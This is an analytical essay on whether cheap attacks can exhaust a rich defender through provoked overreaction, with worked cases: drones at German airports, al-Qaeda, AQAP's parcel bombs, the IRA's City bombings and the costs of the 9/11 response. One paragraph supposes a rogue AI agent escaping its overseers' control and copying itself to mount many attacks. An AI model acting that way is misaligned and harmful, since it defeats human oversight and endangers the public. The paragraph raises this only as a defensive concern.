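# Economic Exhaustion and Provoked Overreaction: Can Cheap Attacks Turn a Rich Defender's Wealth Against It?

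## What does it mean to exhaust or provoke a richer opponent?

An economic-exhaustion strategy is an attempt to defeat a richer opponent by making it spend or lose more than it can or will sustain. It appeals to guerrillas and terrorist groups, who cannot hope to beat a state in open battle. Some of the opponent's losses come directly from the attacks. The rest come from its reaction, which can include closing airports, hiring guards, searching travellers and sometimes going to war. The reaction can cost much more than the damage, so a weak attacker may have good reason to think more about how its enemy will respond than about what its bombs will destroy. How well the strategy can work depends partly on psychology and partly on fairly simple arithmetic.

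Drones over German airports are a small example of provoking a costly reaction. In 2025, Germany's aviation authority collected 226 reports of drone incidents. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) judged 116 of them relevant, at 25 commercial airports, and estimated that they cost aviation at least €60 million, or as much as €160 million with knock-on delays and further cancellations. Silicon Saxony's *DLR: Drone incidents at German airports cost millions* (2026) lists delays, diversions and cancelled flights in the estimate, but no damage to aircraft, so airlines and airports lost all of this money by reacting. In the largest incident, according to The Insider, drones entered the airspace of Munich airport on two consecutive days in October, and airlines cancelled 81 flights.

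It is unclear whether anyone meant to cause these losses. The authorities rarely find out who was flying the drones, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Drohnen verursachen Millionenkosten an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026) reports that they suspect a mixture of careless hobbyists, intelligence services and terrorists. The German case therefore shows that an expensive disruption can be cheap to cause, but not that anyone had a strategy.

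### Direct damage, response cost and leverage

Three quantities are enough for most of what follows. Direct damage, *d*, is the loss an attack causes by itself, before anyone responds. Response cost, *r*, is everything the defender spends or gives up because of the attack, including delay, lost trade and wars. The attacker's outlay, *a*, is what the attacker spent. From these come two ratios:

leverage = (*d* + *r*) / *a*

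provoked share = *r* / (*d* + *r*)

Leverage is the defender's total loss for each dollar or euro the attacker spends. The provoked share is the part of that loss that comes from the defender's own response.

For the German drones, *d* is zero on DLR's accounting, which makes the provoked share 100 percent. Leverage can only be estimated. Assuming each of the 116 relevant flights cost its operator €1,000, the total outlay is €116,000 and leverage is between 520 and 1,380, depending on which of DLR's totals one uses. But an attacker also pays for its failures, and adding the other 110 reported incidents roughly halves the figure. Outsiders usually know less about *a* than about any other term in the formula, so published leverage figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Attackers also risk prison as well as money. Flying a drone within 1.5 kilometres of a German airport can bring a sentence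 of up to ten years, which matters a good deal to a group with few members.

The anthrax letters sent to Congressional offices and media organisations in the United States in 2001 are a messier example, because they killed five people and sickened 17. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports that researchers at Concordia University in Montreal later put the cost of testing and decontaminating buildings at $320 million. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) cites an FBI estimate of $1 billion for the clean-up. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million, a round number of the kind US regulators use, and ignore the illnesses, *d* is $50 million. The provoked share is then 86 percent on the Concordia figure and 95 percent on the FBI's. In 2004 Congress also passed the Project BioShield Act, which provided $5.6 billion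 over ten years for vaccines and drugs. Attributing all of that spending to the letters would push the share above 99 percent but would be hard to defend, since by then Congress had other reasons to fear biological weapons.

Some costs are hard to assign to *r* or *d*. Cleaning the Brentwood mail centre in Washington took more than two years and cost $130 million. The cleanup was a response to the attack, but without it the Postal Service would have lost the use of the building, and that loss belongs in *d*. Moving an item from *r* to *d* changes the provoked share but not the total, so leverage is the more reliable of the two ratios when a cost is hard to classify.

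A large provoked share also doesn't prove overreaction, which here means a response that costs more than the expected harm it prevents, judged on what was known at the time. Decontaminating a building full of spores is plainly sensible, and closing a runway may be too. At DLR's lower estimate, the average German incident cost about half a million euros. If a crash would cost €1 billion (an invented figure), a closure at that price is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than about one in 2,000. Even a hobby drone can badly damage an aircraft at speed, and some of the drones may not belong to hobbyists. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reported on an armed drone at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026. That discovery cannot justify the closures of 2025, but airport managers already knew then that a parcel had caught fire at the same airport's logistics centre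 in July 2024, part of a sabotage campaign that prosecutors in three countries attribute to Russian military intelligence. However, DLR's researchers warn that disruption can leave individual flights short of reserve fuel, so a closure also carries some danger.

### Why high leverage is not exhaustion

Leverage describes one attack, or the average of several. Exhaustion depends on the total, and on how much the defender has to lose.

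Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 on each attack, and each attack does $500,000 of direct damage and provokes a response costing $9.5 million. The defender loses $10 million per attack, so leverage is 1,000 and the provoked share is 95 percent. Suppose also that the defender is a rich state with $20 billion of slack, meaning the amount it can lose in a year before it has to give up anything it cares about. Four attacks a year would cost it $40 million, or 0.2 percent of its slack, which would barely affect the state as a whole.

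If the attacker carries out 4,000 attacks a year instead of four, leverage is still exactly 1,000, but the yearly loss rises to $40 billion, twice what the defender can spare.

In general, if the attacker strikes *n* times a year and the defender's slack is *S*, exhaustion requires

*n* × (*d* + *r*) > *S*

Since the attacker spends *n* × *a* in a year, this means its yearly spending must exceed *S* divided by the leverage. In the example that threshold is $20 million, reached at 2,000 attacks. Leverage appeals to a poor attacker mainly because it shrinks the budget needed to hurt a rich opponent. The attacker still needs some money, though, and money may not be its tightest limit. Four thousand attacks a year is about eleven every day, and an organisation that can keep that up while the police arrest its members and seize its equipment is no longer especially weak.

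A non-human attacker might differ most from a human one in how easily it can repeat attacks. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of the people responsible for it. Because software can copy itself and does not need to recruit, such an agent might find it much easier than a guerrilla cell would to launch many attacks in a day. Its opponents could use defensive AI services, which do bounded security tasks, such as finding flaws or monitoring networks, without open-ended goals of their own. If those services made each response cheaper, they would bring leverage back down. Both points are inferences from how software works, and the history of human conflict cannot settle either.

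Two things complicate this inequality. First, *S* depends on will as well as wealth. A government may be able to afford $40 billion a year and still give up at $5 billion because voters see no point in going on. Nobody can calculate *S* from financial data alone, and even the defender may not know it in advance.

The other complication is that *r* rarely stays fixed as attacks go on. Later attacks become cheaper to absorb because defenders learn and because some spending covers many attacks. Drones shut London's Gatwick airport for 33 hours in December 2018. *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million* (Detrick, 2019) reports that the airport then planned a drill to handle the next incident better. The German government told the Bundestag that it had set aside €30 million for detecting and stopping drones at airports where the federal police are responsible. That equipment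 does not need replacing after every sighting.

But losses can also grow faster than the number of attacks. Germany recorded 118 drone incidents in 2024, and DLR put the damage that year at half a million euros. In 2025 the number of incidents roughly doubled, while the damage was at least 120 times as high. Much of the difference comes from a few long disruptions at big hubs. According to Florian Linke, who heads DLR's air transport institute, costs jump once the system has used up its spare capacity. An attacker who could reliably push a network past that point would need far fewer attacks to cause a given loss than the average loss per attack suggests. A single attack can also start a programme that the defender pays for over years, even if the attacker never returns.

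### Attrition, provocation and the cost-exchange ratio

Attrition, provocation and an unfavourable cost-exchange ratio are three different ways of losing money to a weaker enemy, and they are easy to confuse. Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, treat the first two as separate strategies, alongside intimidation, spoiling and outbidding. An airport can illustrate all three ways of losing money.

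In attrition, the attacker's own strikes wear the defender down. Drones carrying explosives hit the airport's fuel tanks and parked aircraft week after week. The loss is mostly *d*, and it would continue even if the airport did nothing.

In provocation, the attacker wants a response that harms the defender or helps the attacker. For example, a drone carrying nothing hovers near a runway, and the airport closes. The loss is mostly *r*, and most of it would disappear if the airport stayed open, though flights would then risk a collision. Provocation depends on the attacker's intent, so a high provoked share cannot establish it. The German figures would be the same if every pilot had been a hobbyist who didn't mean to close an airport.

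The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one more attack divided by the cost of launching it. If the airport fires one €20,000 interceptor at each €1,000 drone, the ratio is 20. Firing is worth the money, and so not an overreaction, if each drone would otherwise do €100,000 of damage. The airport still spends twenty times as much as its enemy on each attack, but it would lose more if it stopped firing and let the drones through.

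These mechanisms call for different remedies. Restraint helps a great deal against provocation but hardly at all against attrition, where the defender has to stop the attacks or make their targets harder to damage. A defender facing a bad cost-exchange ratio needs a cheaper interceptor. A defender that mistakes attrition for provocation may hold back while the enemy wears it down, and one that makes the opposite mistake pays for a response the enemy wanted. Real campaigns mix the mechanisms, which makes both mistakes more likely.

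### Where the idea of provocation comes from

Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian revolutionary, clearly states provocation as an aim in his manual for urban guerrillas fighting the country's military dictatorship. Its chapter *Popular Support* (Marighella, 1969) describes a sequence in which guerrilla attacks leave the government "no alternative except to intensify its repression". The police search houses, arrest innocent people and close off streets until life in the city becomes unbearable, but still fail to catch the guerrillas. The public stops cooperating with the government and blames it for the violence, and the guerrillas respond by making the government's position worse. Marighella also seeks attrition through attacks on tax collection and foreign companies, but his main aim is political, to make the regime lose its support through its own response, whatever that response costs in money.

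Marighella's argument is weakest on blame, because he asserts that people will hold the government responsible but gives no reason why they should not turn on the guerrillas. By the mid-1970s the tactic was familiar enough for outsiders to describe it. Pierre (1976), in *Focus on Terrorism*, wrote that the Tupamaros in Uruguay and the People's Revolutionary Army in Argentina sought popular support by inducing governments "to react harshly". The Tupamaros succeeded in provoking a harsh reaction, but much of the public backed a military coup, which destroyed both the group and Uruguay's democracy.

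David Fromkin, an American writer, gave the idea its general form in a 1975 essay, "The Strategy of Terrorism". *The Real Threat From Oklahoma City* (Smith and Thomas, 1998) quotes his argument that terrorism "achieves its goal not through its acts but through the response to its acts". Violence creates fear, which leads someone else to do what the terrorist wanted but could not do alone. On this account, a terrorist bombs a bridge to make the government respond, whereas an army would bomb it to destroy it.

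Fromkin's account is too broad as a description of all terrorism if "response" means a self-defeating one. A kidnapper who demands the release of prisoners wants the government to give in, and Smith and Thomas list recognition, intimidation and coercion as objectives distinct from provocation. They also think that provocation works best when the attacker hits the government directly and does it serious damage, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of provoking a great power cheaply. But Fromkin's account usefully leaves open what the response will be. For Marighella it was repression, but it could equally be spending, as it was for al-Qaeda's leaders when they spoke of bankrupting the United States.

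## Did al-Qaeda plan to bankrupt the United States, and had the method worked before?

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's founder, said in 2004 that he meant to bankrupt the United States. Three years had passed since al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and American troops were already fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, so he had every reason to describe whatever had happened as his plan. He also cited a precedent, the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, which he remembered as a bankruptcy. Both the plan and the precedent look weaker when checked against other evidence, though neither is pure invention.

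### What bin Laden claimed in 2004

The main text is *Full Text of Osama bin Laden's Remarks on Videotape* (bin Laden, 2004), a message to the American people dated 29 October, four days before a presidential election. Bin Laden says that he and the Afghan mujahideen "bled Russia for 10 years until it went bankrupt", and that al-Qaeda is continuing the same policy against America. He cites President Bush's recent use of emergency funds to carry on two wars as evidence that his "bleed-until-bankruptcy plan" is succeeding.

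Bin Laden claimed that al-Qaeda spent $500,000 on the attacks and that America lost more than $500 billion in the attacks and their aftermath, so every al-Qaeda dollar defeated a million American ones. That ratio combines direct damage with the cost of the response. His figure for al-Qaeda's spending is about right, since the US government's 9/11 Commission put it at $400,000 to $500,000, according to the Inquirer's *Post-9/11, US economy pays steep price*. He credited the $500 billion figure to a British diplomat and others lecturing at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, and it does not establish what the United States actually spent. He also counted a budget deficit of more than a trillion dollars, although tax cuts and a recession explain a good deal of the borrowing in those years. He left out al-Qaeda's own losses from the American response, which by 2004 included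 its Afghan sanctuary and most of its leaders.

In the best-known passage, bin Laden says al-Qaeda need only send two fighters "to the farthest point East" to raise a piece of cloth with its name on it, and the generals will race there. America will then suffer human, economic and political losses and gain nothing except some benefits for private companies. This is almost pure provocation, because in his account the fighters do no direct damage and all the losses come from the American response.

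Bin Laden then qualifies the boast, saying that anyone who looks closely cannot call al-Qaeda "the sole factor in achieving these spectacular gains", because the White House opened new fronts to keep arms, oil and reconstruction companies busy. This is a real concession, but it also suited his audience. He wanted American voters to blame their government, and he tells them that they are the real losers. Thomas Hegghammer (2003), in *Dokumentasjon om al-Qa‘ida*, a collection of nearly 90 statements by the group's leaders, warns that they tailored some texts to Western audiences, some to Muslims and some to their own members. Yet most Americans would not have heard the bankruptcy passage at first, because it came from parts of the tape that had not aired. The New York Sun's *Bin Laden Vows To Bleed US Into Bankruptcy* reported this when an Arab television station released a full transcript.

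### Operation Hemorrhage

Six years later al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), made the same argument with much smaller numbers. In late October 2010 it put two parcels on freight planes bound for the United States. The parcels were addressed to synagogues in Chicago and held printer toner cartridges containing PETN, a hard-to-detect explosive. Authorities intercepted one in Dubai and the other in Britain. Several countries, including the United States and Canada, then banned cargo or flights from Yemen.

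AQAP devoted a special issue of *Inspire*, its English-language magazine, to its Operation Hemorrhage. An AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the issue at length. AQAP said the operation cost $4,200 in total and took three months, and predicted that Western countries would spend billions on new security. "This is what we call leverage," it wrote. It described its approach as a "strategy of a thousand cuts", in which small and frequent attacks would replace operations on the scale of September 11.

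They also explained why they considered the attack a success even though nothing exploded. They wrote that their objective had been economic from the start and that they had set two tests. The packages had to get past the latest security equipment, and the resulting fear had to make the West spend billions on new procedures. Neither test required an explosion, but AQAP published them a few weeks after the interceptions, when it already knew which ones it could pass. The group had also built working bombs, which suggests that it would have welcomed an explosion too.

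A second problem is that the magazine was part of the operation. A group that wants to frighten a government into spending can add to the fear at no further cost by saying that more parcels are coming and that it does "not mind at all in this stage if they are intercepted". AQAP would have wanted to say this whether or not it was true. The issue also can't show what bin Laden had intended nine years earlier. Letters found in his last hideout show that AQAP's founders took the al-Qaeda name in 2009 without telling him, and that he was unhappy with them.

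The spending would also have fallen well short of exhausting the American economy. If each operation led to a billion dollars of new spending, an arbitrary figure at the low end of AQAP's "billions", leverage would be about 240,000. But a team that needs three months for an operation can carry out only four a year, and $4 billion a year was about 0.03 percent of American output in 2010. AQAP would have needed many more teams working at once to do serious harm, and no steady run of parcel bombs followed. The Investigative Project on Terrorism, an American advocacy group, cites estimates of 50 to 300 members and suggests that AQAP may have turned to parcels partly to avoid losing any of them. *Inspire* similarly called a parcel a good bargain compared with putting a fighter on a plane.

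### A plan, or a story told afterwards?

Before September 2001, bin Laden usually described a much quicker victory. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Twenty Years’ War* (2016) recounts that he declared war on the United States in 1996 to drive its forces out of Saudi Arabia. In the same declaration, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Why bin Laden's callous strategy failed*, he claimed that Americans would flee the region if someone attacked them seriously, as they had left Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and Somalia a decade later. He told CNN much the same in 1997 and added Vietnam as an example. This is hard to square with a plan to bankrupt America over many years, which would require it to keep fighting rather than withdraw after one serious attack.

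Some evidence does suggest that al-Qaeda was setting a trap. Bin Laden expected retaliation after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000, but none came. According to the 9/11 Commission, an intelligence source reported in February 2001 that "the big instructor", probably bin Laden, often complained that the United States had not yet attacked. The source said this man wanted the United States to attack and would launch something bigger if it did not. Two days before September 11, al-Qaeda agents murdered Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Afghan commander whom the CIA had been courting as an ally and whose help any American invasion would have needed.

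A 2011 column in the Bangor Daily News, *The bin Laden 9/11 strategy*, argues that bin Laden knew the United States would invade Afghanistan and wanted it stuck there as the Soviet army had been. The columnist grants that bin Laden never said so beforehand. Someone setting such a trap would keep quiet about it, so his silence doesn't disprove the theory, but it leaves only indirect evidence for it. According to The Week's *Did bin Laden succeed in bankrupting America?*, the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross counts bankrupting the United States among bin Laden's fundamental goals.

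These signs have other explanations. The report from February 2001 comes from one source, who may not have been describing bin Laden. The word "attack" could also have meant cruise missiles like those President Clinton had fired at al-Qaeda's camps in 1998. Bin Laden's precautions after the Cole bombing fit that reading. He emptied his Kandahar compound and sent his deputies to separate places so that one strike could not kill them all. Massoud was the Taliban's main enemy, so murdering him also did al-Qaeda's hosts a valuable favor.

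The captured documents are stronger evidence against the idea that al-Qaeda set a trap. Nelly Lahoud (2021), in *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success*, draws on nearly 6,000 pages of al-Qaeda's internal communications, which American commandos took from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in 2011. She finds that he never anticipated a war. He thought a "decisive blow" would send Americans into the streets, as in the Vietnam years, to demand that their government leave Muslim countries. In 2002 notes on how the idea arose, he wrote that the attack was meant to destroy "the myth of American invincibility". When the invasion came, he had no plan for his organisation's survival. Lahoud told CBS News in *Exposing al Qaeda's Secrets* that al-Qaeda had expected at most a limited airstrike.

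Other specialists reach similar conclusions from different material. In *9/11* (2016), Peter Bergen finds no evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders prepared for an American invasion, only that they evacuated camps in case of missile strikes. The historian Anne Stenersen, in the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The Future of Al-Qaeda* (2018), describes members as shocked by the size of the response. She adds that some insiders had opposed the attacks because they feared the consequences, so at least some in the group could imagine a heavy response, but they saw it as a reason not to attack.

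Bin Laden's 2004 speech fits this account better than it fits a trap. He says the results "exceeded all expectations". He also says, without mentioning money, that the idea of destroying towers in America came to him as he looked at demolished towers in Lebanon after Israel's 1982 invasion, and that he wanted to punish the United States in kind and deter it.

Bin Laden was already making the economic argument in 2001. Alan Cullison, an American reporter who bought a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul, published some of its contents in *The Atlantic* in 2004. They include a letter from bin Laden to the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, dated 3 October 2001, four days before the bombing of Afghanistan began. In it he predicts that a campaign there would burden the American economy for years and leave the United States, like the Soviet Union, with no choice but to withdraw and shrink. Later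 that month he told an Al Jazeera interviewer that economic damage was the attacks' main accomplishment, as Gartenstein-Ross notes in the Ottawa Citizen (2013). Both statements came after the attacks, but bin Laden wrote the letter privately to an ally before the United States responded. Some caution about the letter is still warranted, because he needed to reassure a host who was about to lose his country.

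The evidence suggests that bin Laden wanted from the outset to hurt America and drive it out, and that he may well have wanted to provoke some kind of military strike. Exhausting America through a long war probably became the plan in the weeks after September 11, when such a war began to look unavoidable. The 2003 invasion of Iraq then made the plan look much better. Stenersen describes the invasion as a stroke of luck for al-Qaeda, because it seemed to confirm that the West was attacking Muslims and it brought in recruits. Saif al-Adel, one of the group's military commanders, claimed in 2005 that the attacks had been designed from the start to provoke America into serious mistakes. Bergen regards this as a later invention. In 2004, Abu Musab al-Suri, a jihadist who had known bin Laden since the 1980s, had written that September 11 destroyed the Taliban's emirate, the movement's greatest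 achievement.

By 2010 bin Laden evidently believed his own claim about bankrupting the United States, since he repeated it in private letters. Late that year he assured Mullah Omar that America's "wise men" were urging cuts to the Pentagon's budget because of the national debt, according to the Long War Journal's *Osama Bin Laden's Files*. In another 2010 letter, marked top secret, he proposed attacks on crude oil tankers, comparing oil to blood and arguing that heavy bleeding weakens a man even if it does not kill him. Al-Qaeda never carried out the plan. Its campaign had come much closer to exhausting al-Qaeda than the United States, and its treasury had held only $200,000 in 2006, as Lahoud told CBS News.

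### Did Afghanistan bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Bin Laden had raised money for the war against the Soviet army in the 1980s and fought in it. According to an essay published by Middle East Transparent, he and his followers regarded the Soviet collapse as a Muslim victory and expected the Americans to be the easier opponent. For them the precedent supported two different hopes, that a superpower could be worn down over a decade and that a soft one would give up quickly.

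The war's cost to Moscow does not look ruinous. In a 1987 paper, *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan*, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had spent about 15 billion roubles on the war from the invasion in December 1979 to the end of 1986, or roughly 2 billion a year. Soviet output in the mid-1980s was about 800 billion roubles a year by official figures, so the war took around 0.3 percent of it. The analysts judged that the war had not been a substantial drain on the economy, although its cost was rising faster than defence spending as a whole.

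Nikolai Ryzhkov, the Soviet prime minister, gave a higher figure in 1989 of 5 billion roubles a year, or 45 billion in all. The annual figure is about 0.6 percent of Soviet output. Western estimates of total Soviet defence spending clustered around 15 percent of output, so even on Ryzhkov's figure the war took up perhaps 4 percent of defence spending. All these shares are rough because the state set Soviet prices, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to make the war a plausible cause of bankruptcy.

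The Soviet state did run out of money, but for other reasons. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cost the treasury a reliable source of tax revenue, and the government kept subsidising food and loss-making factories. By the end of the decade the budget deficit was approaching a tenth of output. Ending the war would have closed only a small part of that gap, and the finances kept getting worse after it ended. Bin Laden also has the order of events wrong. Gorbachev was calling Afghanistan a bleeding wound by early 1986, and the last troops left in February 1989, before the worst of the fiscal crisis and almost three years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

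The war was expensive for the Soviet Union's opponents too. The United States spent about $3 billion arming the mujahideen, and Saudi Arabia roughly matched it. Ryzhkov's 45 billion roubles were about $70 billion at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the rouble, so the Soviet Union spent at most about $12 for every dollar the two countries spent. Bin Laden claimed a ratio of a million to one for September 11. The 12-to-1 ratio also leaves out Afghan losses, which may have included a million lives. Arab volunteers like bin Laden played a small part in the fighting, but he gave them much of the credit.

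A better case that the war helped to break the Soviet state has little to do with money. In *The Afghanistan War and the Breakdown of the Soviet Union* (1999), Rafael Reuveny and Aseem Prakash call the war a key factor, though not the only one, and describe four effects. Defeat changed Soviet leaders' minds about using force to hold their empire together. It discredited the army, which had helped unite a country of many nationalities, and showed the non-Russian republics that the army could lose. The war also undermined the state's legitimacy in those republics, where many people saw it as a Russian war fought partly with their sons. Finally, it brought new people into politics, as veterans formed organisations and journalists used the war to test the limits of Gorbachev's openness.

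This argument helps to explain why Moscow used so little force when its allies in Eastern Europe fell in 1989 and when the republics began to leave, which the budget figures cannot explain. But it is hard to tell how much of that restraint came from the war in Afghanistan. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians had wanted independence since Stalin annexed their countries in 1940, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to avoid bloodshed, including a need for Western credit. Reuveny and Prakash show several ways the war could have mattered, but they cannot show that the Soviet Union would have survived without it.

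In terms of the earlier inequality, the war used up very little of the Soviet Union's wealth but a good deal of its leaders' willingness to fight. That precedent could still encourage a guerrilla, but it doesn't support what bin Laden told his followers, that draining a superpower's treasury brings it down.

### The IRA's bombs in the City of London

The Provisional IRA, which fought from 1969 to end British rule in Northern Ireland, targeted wealth more directly. It waged a war of attrition, as Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca explains in *Terrorism as War of Attrition* (2004). Its training manual, the Green Book, listed damage to financial interests alongside killing as a way to make the British presence unsustainable. The IRA's leaders at first badly misjudged how much Britain would bear. In 1971 they thought that killing 36 soldiers might be enough, because Britain had lost that many before leaving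 Aden, its colony in Arabia, and they later raised the number to 80. Britain stayed even after the IRA killed 235 people in 1972 alone.

Twenty years later the IRA attacked a far more valuable target, London's financial district, the City of London. On the evening of 10 April 1992 it exploded a truck bomb outside the Baltic Exchange, killing three people. On the morning of Saturday 24 April 1993 it set off another in nearby Bishopsgate, killing a press photographer. The first bomb is usually estimated to have caused £800 million of damage, more than the government had paid out for all bomb damage in Northern Ireland since the conflict began. Estimates for the second range from £350 million to £1 billion. Insurance-industry tables later listed insured property losses of roughly $670 million for the first bomb and $900 million for the second.

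The bombs were homemade. The Bishopsgate bomb was about a tonne of fertiliser explosive in a stolen tipper truck, so its materials cannot have cost more than a few thousand pounds. If we assume that each bomb cost £10,000 including storage and transport, a figure we invented for this estimate, leverage was at least 35,000. Nearly all of this loss was direct damage, unlike the September 11 figure.

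The more dangerous effect came through insurance. Late in 1992 reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, announced that they would stop covering terrorist damage in mainland Britain. Without cover, banks would not lend against an office block and developers would not build one, so the loss of insurance after two or three bombs might have harmed the City more than the IRA could ever have done with explosives alone. The government became the reinsurer of last resort. Under a 1993 act, insurers paid premiums into a mutual fund called Pool Re, and the Treasury promised to cover any losses the fund could not, which it has never had to do. The buildings were as fragile as before, but spreading the losses across thousands of policyholders greatly raised the damage the City could absorb.

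After Bishopsgate the police closed most of the streets leading into the City and watched the remaining entrances with checkpoints and cameras. People soon called the cordon the "ring of steel". It delayed drivers and cost the City some money, and a bomber could still drive somewhere else. The IRA did this in 1996, bombing London's Docklands in February and the centre of Manchester in June.

The IRA could not have repeated the City bombings every week. Sánchez-Cuenca finds in the annual figures that more IRA killings tended to lead to more arrests after a lag, because each attack gave the police information. Supporters also disliked civilian deaths, which helps explain why the IRA telephoned warnings and struck when offices were mostly empty. Two attacks about a year apart cost Britain at most £1.8 billion, about 0.25 percent of a year's output, and the big foreign banks did not leave London.

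The political effect of the bombs is still disputed. Republicans have credited them with forcing ministers to take negotiation seriously, and the timing lends this view some support. The British and Irish governments issued a joint declaration on Northern Ireland's future in December 1993, and the IRA announced a ceasefire in August 1994. But British officials had been in secret contact with the IRA since before the first of these bombs, and the minister responsible for Northern Ireland had declared in 1990 that Britain had no selfish strategic or economic interest there. The bombs may have improved the IRA's bargaining position or hurried ministers along, but they did not win its main demand. Under the 1998 agreement, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom until a majority of its people vote to leave.

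## What did the response to September 11 cost, and how much of it was excessive?

Al-Qaeda spent about half a million dollars on September 11. The attacks themselves cost the United States more than $100 billion, and two decades of response bring the total to about $8 trillion. Washington chose to spend nearly all of the difference, and some of that money was well spent.

### The bill, layer by layer

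A 25th-anniversary tally in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, values the 2,977 lives lost at a little over $16 billion in 2025 dollars. Compensation and medical care for people whom the attacks injured or made ill add roughly $30 billion. Lost output adds $80 billion to $160 billion, mostly because people flew and travelled less for two years. Brookings' *The World After 9/11* puts the property damage at about $100 billion. These estimates may overlap, so $200 billion is a reasonable round figure for direct damage. Part of the loss from reduced travel should count as a cost of the response, since many people who could have flown chose not to.

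The federal budget for domestic security doubled between fiscal years 2001 and 2002 and had doubled again by 2008. The City Journal tally assumes that this spending would have grown by 3 percent a year without the attacks and counts everything above that, which comes to nearly $1 trillion through 2017. Extending the pattern to 2025 gives $1.4 trillion, but that figure is closer to guesswork because the official series stops in 2017.

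The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks, has also spent roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *25 years after 9/11* (Rowland, 2026). The two totals match by coincidence. The department absorbed 22 existing agencies, and most of its budget goes to borders, immigration, customs, disasters and other work that would have cost money anyway.

The wars cost far more. Costs of War's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) estimates that the federal government had spent or committed more than $8 trillion on them by 2021. Costs of War is a research group at Brown University whose scholars are openly critical of the wars. The components below come from the group's *U.S. Federal Budget*, except the figure for care already provided to veterans, which is roughly what remains of the total after subtracting the other items.

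| Component | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Overseas war operations | $2.3 trillion |
| Interest already paid on war borrowing | $1.0 trillion |
| Growth in the Pentagon's ordinary budget | $0.9 trillion |
| Preventing and countering terrorism at home | $1.1 trillion |
| Veterans' care already provided | $0.5 trillion |
| Future veterans' care, to about 2050 | $2.2 trillion |
| Total | $8.0 trillion |

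The first five items add up to $5.8 trillion, the amount the government had spent or requested through fiscal year 2022 according to Crawford's *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2021). The Pentagon item is the most speculative because it depends on a guess about how large the ordinary military budget would have been without the wars.

The $8 trillion total includes future veterans' care but excludes interest after 2022. CBS News reported that this interest could bring the interest bill above $6.5 trillion by 2050. Adding it to the total would be misleading. If a government borrows $100 and later repays it with interest, those payments are worth $100 in today's money. Counting both the original $100 and the interest counts the same cost twice, and the $8 trillion already does this with $1 trillion of interest. Veterans' care is a real additional cost, though $2.2 trillion spread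 over thirty years is worth less than $2.2 trillion today.

But the project also leaves out spending by state and local governments, private firms and foreign allies, which makes its total too low. Nor does a budget figure include deaths. The project estimates that war violence had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people by 2023, including at least 408,000 civilians. Very few of the dead were American, so a calculation of American losses leaves out most of the human loss that followed the attacks.

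### How much of it did the attack provoke?

The war in Afghanistan is easy to attribute to September 11, because the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda and the bombing began less than four weeks after the attacks. Iraq had no part in the attacks. Many people hold that they made the invasion of Iraq possible, by making Congress and the public willing to support it, but did not require it. Brookings calls September 11 an indirect cause of the Iraq war, and City Journal includes the war in the cost of the attacks only "more debatably".

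Costs of War puts the wars in Iraq and Syria at $2.89 trillion through 2023, including $1.1 trillion for veterans' future care. Subtracting the $2.89 trillion from the $8 trillion total leaves about $5.1 trillion, although the two figures cover slightly different years. The table uses $200 billion for direct damage and $500,000 for the attackers' spending. It mixes dollars of different years, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

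| What counts as response | Response cost | Leverage | Provoked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 400,000 | 0% |
| City Journal, without Iraq | $2 trillion | 4.4 million | 91% |
| City Journal, with Iraq | $3 trillion | 6.4 million | 94% |
| Costs of War, without Iraq and Syria | $5.1 trillion | 10.6 million | 96% |
| Costs of War, complete | $8 trillion | 16.4 million | 98% |

Leaving out Iraq reduces leverage by about a third on either account, but the ratio still far exceeds the million to one that bin Laden boasted of. A historian adding up what followed from September 11 has good reason to include Iraq, but an estimate of what another attack could achieve should exclude it. The invasion depended on an administration with its own reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone, and no attacker could count on finding another such administration.

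The leverage ratios also overstate what al-Qaeda achieved for its money, because they count only the half a million dollars spent on the plot. The attack depended on camps, recruits and an organisation to run them, so most groups that could find half a million dollars could not have carried it out. The 9/11 Commission reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to sustain. Adding one year of that to the cost of the plot cuts the highest leverage in the table from 16.4 million to about 270,000, which is still extraordinary.

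### Was the United States exhausted?

Washington spent the $5.8 trillion over about 21 years, which was around 1.7 percent of the roughly $350 trillion the American economy produced in that time. That share is nearly three times what the Soviet Union spent in Afghanistan by Ryzhkov's figure, though the Soviet Union was much less able to afford its war. The American economy still grew by nearly half between 2001 and 2021, after inflation.

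Debt gives the bankruptcy claim slightly more support. Federal debt held by the public rose by about $21 trillion between 2001 and 2022. If the government borrowed all of the $5.8 trillion, the response accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise. Costs of War describes the conflicts as "credit card wars" because Congress borrowed for them instead of raising taxes. But Congress also borrowed for tax cuts, bank rescues and the pandemic response, so the debt cannot clearly be matched to particular spending. Debt held by the public is now a little over $30 trillion, or about a year's output. The $39 trillion that Fortune (2026) gives for the national debt also includes money the government owes to its own trust funds.

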